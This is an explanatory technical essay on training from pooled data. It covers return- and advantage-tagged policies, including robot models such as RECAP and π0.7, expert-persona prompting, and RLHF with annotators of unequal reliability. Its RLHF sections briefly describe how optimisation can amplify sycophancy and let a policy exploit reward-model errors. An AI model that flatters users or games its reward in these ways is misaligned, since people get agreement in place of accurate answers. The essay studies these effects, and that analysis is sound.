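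In many tasks nobody has rated the demonstrators, but each recording has a return. A developer can use the return as the tag in training, then specify a high return when running the model. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the idea from learners that collect their own experience to later work on fixed datasets. The best-known version is the Decision Transformer of 2021. It reads a recording as a sequence of states, actions and the return still to come, and predicts the next action (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). *RvS* (2021) put such methods in a common framework, in which the tag can be a goal to reach or an average future reward.

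Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use Bayes' rule to show what an ideal model learns. If β(a|s) is the pooled policy and g is the requested return, the model takes action a in state s with probability

$$\pi(a|s,g) = \beta(a|s)\,\frac{P(g|s,a)}{P(g|s)}$$

The model therefore favours actions that often came before the requested return in the data. These actions may have been lucky rather than good, as with the earlier method of weighting recordings by their scores.

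*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates this with a choice of three actions that appear equally often in the data. One always gives a return of 1. Another is a gamble that returns 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average overall. Of the recordings with a return of 1, two-thirds show the safe action and one-third the gamble. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average return is 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5 = −0.17. More data wouldn't help, because the recordings tagged with a return of 1 exclude every case in which the gamble lost.

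Luck can also hide a difference in skill. Suppose a skilled demonstrator supplies 10% of the recordings and succeeds in 90% of attempts, while a novice supplies the other 90% and succeeds in 10%. Each demonstrator's successes then make up 9% of all recordings, so a model asked for success copies each of them half the time and succeeds 50% of the time. Ordinary cloning would succeed 18% of the time, and a model given a tag naming the skilled demonstrator would succeed 90% of the time. Requesting a different return would not raise the success rate to 90%, because the only returns in the data are 0 for failure and 1 for success. This is one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, with numbers added.

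They also prove when the method works. Suppose each step has at most a probability ε of departing from its usual result, the requested return occurs in at least a fraction α of recordings from each starting state, and a recording lasts H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. If the request is updated as rewards come in, the policy falls short of it by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

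With ε = 0.001, α = 0.1 and H = 10, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. If nothing after the start is random and the best possible return appears in the data, an ideal model achieves that return.

Even when chance plays no part in the outcome, the best return may be too rare in the data to learn from. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, the number of recordings needed for a task of H steps grows as 10 to the power H/2, or ten billion for 20 steps, because almost no recording contains good choices throughout. The method also can't generally join the good part of one recording to the good part of another. In the earlier two-stage task, where each demonstrator scored in only one stage, every recording has a return of 1. No recording is tagged with the return of 2 that a user might ask for, although the data contains the right actions for both stages.

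Paster and colleagues deal with luck by changing the tag. Their method, ESPER, sorts recordings into groups that reflect what the agent did but not how chance events turned out. It then tags each recording with its group's average return. In the gambling task, lucky and unlucky gambles get the same low tag, and a model asked for the highest tag always takes the safe action. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, ESPER raised the best win rate from 57% with ordinary return tags to 81%.

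### Robot policies that take an advantage tag

Recent robot systems tag short stretches of action instead of whole recordings. The *advantage* of an action is the expected return after taking it minus the average return from the same state. In the example of the skilled demonstrator and the novice, the average return is 0.18, so the advantage is 0.72 for the skilled action and −0.08 for the novice's. Tagging only actions with a positive advantage would correctly identify the skilled action, even in attempts that failed through bad luck.

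*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, using a method called RECAP. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and a network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. If it predicts 300 remaining steps at one moment and 220 after 50 more steps, the robot is 30 steps ahead of expectations, and this lead is its advantage. Training examples whose advantage exceeds a threshold get the text "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". At run time the robot always receives the positive tag.

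Each recorded action has only one observed outcome, so luck shortly after the action can still affect its tag. RECAP also tags every human correction as positive, which assumes that the people correcting the robot always act well.

The tag can be made to count for more than it did in the data. If I stands for the positive tag, RECAP's general formula is

$$\hat\pi(a|s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s,I)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)}\right)^{\beta}$$

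where π_ref is the policy that produced the pooled data. Setting β to 1 gives ordinary conditioning on the tag, and a larger β exaggerates the difference that the tag makes. With the supervisor's gold tags for A, B and C, β = 2 would raise accuracy from 84.7% to 90.3%, slightly above A's. Like a low temperature, this helps only if the tag favours the right answer, and Amin and colleagues warn that high values can make a robot's actions too extreme. In theory, the tagged policy improves on π_ref if the advantages are accurate, but π_ref represents the pool as a whole, so this doesn't guarantee that it beats the best contributor.

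On folding varied laundry and making espresso, adding the robot's own tagged attempts and human corrections more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved failures. These gains come from the new data as well as the tags. A comparison on a simpler laundry task better isolates the effect of the training method, because every method learned from the same data. RECAP completed far more items per hour than a method that gives high-advantage actions more weight, and more than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

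Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested tags more directly on pooled human demonstrations for Physical Intelligence's next model, *π0.7*. They tagged recordings with their length, a quality score from 1 to 5 given by people, and whether the robot was making a mistake. They then ranked the laundry demonstrations by quality and speed, and trained models on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them, with and without tags. Models trained with tags kept improving as weaker demonstrations were added, while those trained without tags could get worse.

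At run time, π0.7 always receives a quality score of 5, a "no mistake" label, and a target length shorter than 85% of the recordings for that task. It completed more laundry and boxes per hour than the specialised RECAP models, whose attempts were part of its training data. The short target length may explain some of that lead.

Other groups have used the same method. *ROVE* (2026), which trains humanoid robots, marks the 30% of action sequences with the highest advantage as positive. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) applies the same cut-off in a version of RECAP used as a baseline in its study of 96 robots. *RePO-VLA* (2026) compares its method with a reproduction of RECAP's tagging and concludes that the comparison doesn't show either to be better overall. The RECAP data came from ordinary attempts with few severe failures, while RePO-VLA's researchers deliberately caused slips and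 recorded the recoveries. This difference matters because positive tags can't teach a robot to recover from a slip if no recording shows how.

### Asking a language model for expert answers

Users often start a prompt with a phrase such as "You are an expert mathematician". By Bayes' rule, this should improve the answer only if better answers tend to follow such phrases in the training data. Better chess moves tend to follow higher ratings because ratings are calculated from game results, but the word "expert" is a less reliable sign of quality because anyone can write it above a bad answer.

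Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested prompts that tell the model it is an expert on six language models, some with only about 7 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona description, 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that the description makes the model focus on following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. They also cite an earlier study that found no reliable benefit across 162 roles.

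The same expert descriptions also raised scores in five of eight categories on MT-Bench, where a language model scores written answers out of 10. Scores rose by 0.65 points for extracting information and 0.60 for science and engineering, but fell by 0.65 for coding. Hu and colleagues attribute the gains to format and tone more than to knowledge. For example, when prompted as a writing expert, the model wrote an email with a subject line and specific questions.

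Two of the six models had been trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, and they responded differently from the other four. Almost any description improved their scores for reasoning, coding and science, whether or not the expertise it described matched the task, so the extra text seems to have mattered more than the request for skill. Stronger recent models may respond in yet another way.

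## What happens when the pooled labels are preference comparisons?

Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train a policy to produce answers with high scores. If the same mix of careful and careless annotators judges every pair of answers, the careless labels shrink the differences between scores but usually don't change their order. If careless annotators judge different pairs from careful ones, a worse answer can get the top score. Errors that most annotators share, such as favouring long answers, grow as developers optimise the policy. Developers can estimate each annotator's reliability, but whether they should give unreliable annotators less weight depends on what the annotators are there to do.

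### From comparisons to a policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure, known as RLHF. A language model first learns from written demonstrations, as in behaviour cloning. Annotators then choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. A reward model learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model, which is now the policy, to produce answers with higher scores.

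The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

An answer that scores one point higher than another wins 73% of their comparisons, and one that scores two points higher wins 88%. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these win rates, so we can learn only the gaps between scores from comparisons.

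The reward model is a pooled predictor trained with the same cross-entropy penalty as before. Its target is the average, over annotators, of the probability that each prefers one answer to the other, which *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) calls the pooled win probability. But the reward model gives each answer a single score, and these scores may not be able to match the pooled probabilities for every pair.

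The difference from imitation comes in the last step. A cloned policy reproduces the proportions of answers in its data, whereas this policy looks for the highest score. A penalty keeps it close to a reference policy π_ref, usually the model trained on demonstrations. The ideal result is

$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\tau}\right)$$

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. At τ = 0.1, a lead of half a point multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by 148. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but starts from the same formula, so errors in the comparisons affect it too.

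Training a policy against a reward model fitted to preference comparisons can lead it to write better answers than its annotators could, because people can often recognise a better answer more easily than they can produce one. But the policy may also find answers that are unlike any the annotators compared and that score highly only because the reward model generalises badly.

### Careful and careless annotators

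To allow for unequal skill, many methods give annotator i a reliability β_i:

$$P_i(y \text{ beats } y') = \sigma\big(\beta_i\,[r(x,y) - r(x,y')]\big)$$

An annotator with β = 1 follows the original model and chooses an answer that is two points better 88% of the time. With β = 0.25, this falls to 62%. An annotator with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a negative β tends to choose the worse answer.

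Suppose half the annotators have β = 1 and half have β = 0.25, and each comparison goes to one of them at random. An answer one point better wins 64.7% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.60 in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. A true gap of two points corresponds to 1.11. For three answers with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, all compared equally often, the best-fitting scores are 0, 0.57 and 1.15. These scores are in the right order, but the gaps between them are over 40% smaller than the true gaps.

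Pooling preserves the order of the answers because, when all pairs are compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their total wins. A better answer wins more often against every opponent, provided that no annotator has a negative reliability. A developer can partly make up for the smaller gaps by lowering τ. If some pairs are never compared, answers of nearly equal quality can still end up in the wrong order, because large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones.

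### How the wrong answer can win

The order can be badly wrong when annotators' reliability depends on which answers they compare. Suppose a question about a medicine has three candidate answers. Answer a is wrong (true reward 0), answer b is correct and complete (reward 2), and answer c is correct but incomplete (reward 1). Careless annotators with β = 0.25 compare a with b, and careful ones with β = 1 compare a with c.

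| Comparison | Annotators | True gap | Wins for the better answer | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b against a | Careless | 2 | 62.2% | 0.5 |
| c against a | Careful | 1 | 73.1% | 1 |

The reward model gives b a score of 0.5 and c a score of 1, so c, the incomplete answer, ranks higher. These scores reproduce both vote shares exactly, so checking the fit would not reveal the error, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not correct the order. A similar error could occur if long technical answers tended to go to annotators who couldn't check them.

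Comparing b directly with c would help. If all three pairs were compared equally often, b would come first again, though only narrowly if careless annotators made the new comparisons.

The effect on the policy depends on how strongly it is optimised. Suppose the reference policy gives each of the three answers a third of the time.

| Strength of optimisation | Share of b | Share of c | Average true reward |
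|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| τ = 1 | 31% | 51% | 1.12 |
| τ = 0.5 | 24% | 67% | 1.15 |
| τ = 0.1 | 1% | 99% | 1.01 |

Mild optimisation helps because the reward model correctly ranks answer a last. Stronger optimisation also removes b, the best answer, and loses nearly all of the gain. With the true rewards, the average at τ = 0.1 would be almost 2.

### Errors that annotators share

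Adding annotators doesn't remove a preference that they all share, and optimising a policy on their labels can amplify it. Suppose everyone judges a long answer as if it were 0.3 points better than it is. A long answer then beats a short one of equal quality 57% of the time. If the reference policy gives long answers half the time, optimisation at τ = 0.1 multiplies their odds by e³, or about 20, so the optimised policy gives them 95% of the time. Lowering the temperature of a pooled predictor exaggerates a narrow majority in the same way.

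The same calculation applies to a confident tone and to sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user's opinions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing comparisons, which found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. It also summarises the main result of *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026): whether optimisation increases such agreement depends on the covariance between agreement and the learned reward under the original policy.

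The formula for the ideal policy shows why. If h(y) is 1 for answers with some feature and 0 for the rest, then

$$\frac{d}{d(1/\tau)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[h] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(h,\,r)$$

Stronger optimisation against the reward model makes a feature such as confidence more common when answers with it score higher on average than answers without it. This isn't necessarily a fault, because if confident answers really are right more often, a good reward model should also make them more common. The harm comes from the part of the score that reflects annotators' preference for the feature itself.

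The evidence from real systems is less clear than the mathematics. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* notes that earlier studies were mostly observational and often left it unclear whether the learned reward, the optimisation method or a combination was responsible.

### Estimating reliability from comparisons

If the dataset identifies who made each comparison, a developer can estimate reliabilities and rewards together, much as agreement between annotators can reveal their accuracy. The choices depend only on reliability multiplied by the reward gap, so doubling every reward and halving every reliability predicts the same data. Fixing the scale by convention solves this. Reversing the sign of every reward and every reliability also fits the data equally well, and estimates from agreement have a similar problem. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) points out this sign ambiguity in earlier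 work.

These methods would not help in the example of the three answers, because the careless group's votes on a and b fit a reliability of 0.25 and a gap of 2 just as well as a reliability of 1 and a gap of 0.5. The two groups need to judge some of the same pairs. If the careful annotators also compared a with b, they would choose b 88.1% of the time. The log-odds would be 2 for them and 0.5 for the careless group, which would show that the careful group is four times as reliable.

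Crowd-BT, an older model, treats errors differently. In the form given by *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019), annotator i follows the Bradley-Terry model with probability η_i and otherwise follows a reversed version that favours the worse answer. An annotator with η = 0.75 is therefore wrong about a quarter of the time even when one answer is far better. Under the reliability model, errors become rare when the gap between the answers is large enough. That seems more realistic than Crowd-BT for an annotator who is trying, but less realistic for one who sometimes clicks without reading.

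Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, tested the reliability model on two datasets with known right answers. In one, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgments about which of two faces was older. Estimating reliability raised the share of pairs ordered correctly from 79.01% to 79.21%. The gain may have been small because the dataset's builders had already removed workers who failed easy test questions. In the other, 624 workers compared the difficulty of reading passages, and estimating reliability raised the share from 68.04% to 69.59%, though Crowd-BT did slightly better at 70.02%. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated workers who chose at random, always picked the same side or deliberately reversed their answers, the ordinary model got much worse. The methods that estimated reliability held up best, even when 44% of the workers were simulated.

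The survey by Liu and colleagues covers methods that let reliability vary with the type of prompt or the annotator's background. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) estimates how reliability varies with age, location, education and other traits. It uses background information and ratings from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers, and turns the ratings into 42,306 comparisons. Relative to the baseline groups, estimated reliability was 0.28 higher for people aged 55 to 64 and 0.20 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models, but only 0.01 higher for people fluent in English.

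These numbers measure how closely a group's choices follow one shared reward function. PRISM participants rated answers by their own standards, so a group could score low because its members were careless or had different preferences.

The problem is harder when the annotators' identities are unknown. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that comparisons of two answers can't identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary.

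### Inconsistent ratings and different scales

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings don't express a stable preference. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it. Across three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of 281 pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

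Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by dividing the variance of each annotator's ratings on a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance of random sets of the same person's ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13.19 points more harmful on average. The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority judgment on 18.6% of prompts. In a more detailed count, 17 prompts flipped when panels drawn from everyone were replaced with panels of only consistent annotators, and 11 flipped when they were replaced with panels of only inconsistent ones.

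This shows that the choice of annotators matters, but it doesn't show that the filtered judgments are better, because the prompts have no answer key. The measure of inconsistency is also debatable. Prompts on the same theme can differ widely in how harmful they are, so someone who rates a mild one at 20 and a severe one at 90 may look less consistent than someone who rates both at 90. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so a developer couldn't use them to screen annotators in advance.

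Annotators also use rating scales differently, and one person's 80 may mean the same as another's 60. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this by modelling annotator j's rating as

$$\text{rating} = m_j\, r(x,y) + k_j$$

where m_j is how much the annotator stretches the scale and k_j is their starting point. Estimates from a few ratings are unreliable, so the method moves each one towards the average for all annotators. The weight on the annotator's own estimate is T/(T + V), where T is the true variance between annotators and V is the sampling variance of that estimate. For example, if someone's ratings suggest a starting point 20 points above average, but V is three times T, the method uses 5 points.

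On ratings from 1,394 PRISM participants, the typical error in predicting a new rating was 25.5 points with one scale for everyone, 23.7 with a separate scale for each person and 23.3 with PEBS. The PEBS error was 8.58% lower than the single-scale error on PRISM and 9.66% lower on PluriHarms. PEBS needed about five ratings per person to beat the single scale, and it made predictions worse for 28.1% of people. It also failed in a related test that grouped coherence scores by prompt instead of by annotator, where the error more than doubled for two of four base models.

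PEBS stretches or shifts each person's scale, which doesn't change how they rank answers, and accuracy on pairs was 68.3% with and without the correction. Most of the improvement on PRISM came from adjusting for people's starting points, which cancel out when one person compares two answers. The correction matters more when training uses the size of the scores. Raj also relabelled comparisons using the corrected rewards and trained new policies on them. Accuracy on pairs from new people rose by 8.8 percentage points for one model in a single run, and by an average of 12.9 points over seven runs for another.

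### Evidence or a voice

All these methods raise the question of why an annotator's choice should count. More accurate annotators should count for more if their choices are evidence about which answer is right, but accuracy may be the wrong basis for weighting annotators who are there to represent people who will live with the system. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) starts from a target population of annotators and treats the reward model as an approximation of that population's choices. On this view, removing annotators changes what the model is supposed to estimate.

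*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, provide evidence about facts or a community's views, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Each role implies a different policy for weighting their labels.

| Role | Coyne's example | Reason to give someone less weight |
|---|---|---|
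| Extending the designers' judgment | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | They depart from the designers' wishes |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dose correct? | They are often wrong |
| Evidence about a community's views | Are offensive words from popular songs acceptable to repeat? | Their group is over-represented |
| Authority | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election or decline? | Fair representation requires it |

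Developers differ on whether annotators should share the researchers' preferences. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In a project from the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne interprets Anthropic's approach as treating annotators as evidence, partly because the researchers appealed to the wisdom of the crowd.

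When questions have right answers, the case for down-weighting less accurate annotators is strong. Someone who is usually wrong about medication doses should not have equal influence over what the model tells patients.

Developers can treat annotators as people whose views should be represented and still exclude random clicks. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether a response expresses a preference before deciding how to combine preferences. This is a persuasive reason to exclude someone who rates the same greeting 10 and then 100, but it is less persuasive for the annotators they filtered out in PluriHarms. Those annotators were more permissive on average, so excluding them also moved the result towards one side of a disagreement. Coyne's argument implies that if developers removed annotators for disagreeing, they would undermine any claim that the rest speak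 for the public.

Reliability estimates can hide real differences in preference, because an annotator who consistently disagrees with the majority can look like a bad annotator. Suppose 70% of people consistently prefer blunt answers and 30% consistently prefer gentle ones. A method that allows negative reliabilities can model the minority as reliably choosing the worse answer. It then reverses their votes and counts them as further support for bluntness. This correction would be right if the question had a correct answer, such as which dose to give, and the minority had misread the instructions. The comparisons alone can't show which case applies.

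Even with equal weights, the trained policy may rarely give the answer a minority prefers. If 60% of votes favour one answer and the reference policy gives both answers equally often, optimisation at τ = 0.1 leaves the other answer with less than 2% of replies. That is desirable when the majority has chosen the right dose, but harder to justify when both answers are reasonable.

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing annotators, instructions and rules for combining votes to suit each one. Experts could then judge doses while a representative panel judged political neutrality. The developer would still have to decide how to weigh conflicting scores, and Coyne acknowledges that this decision raises the same choice among the designers' judgment, evidence and public authority.
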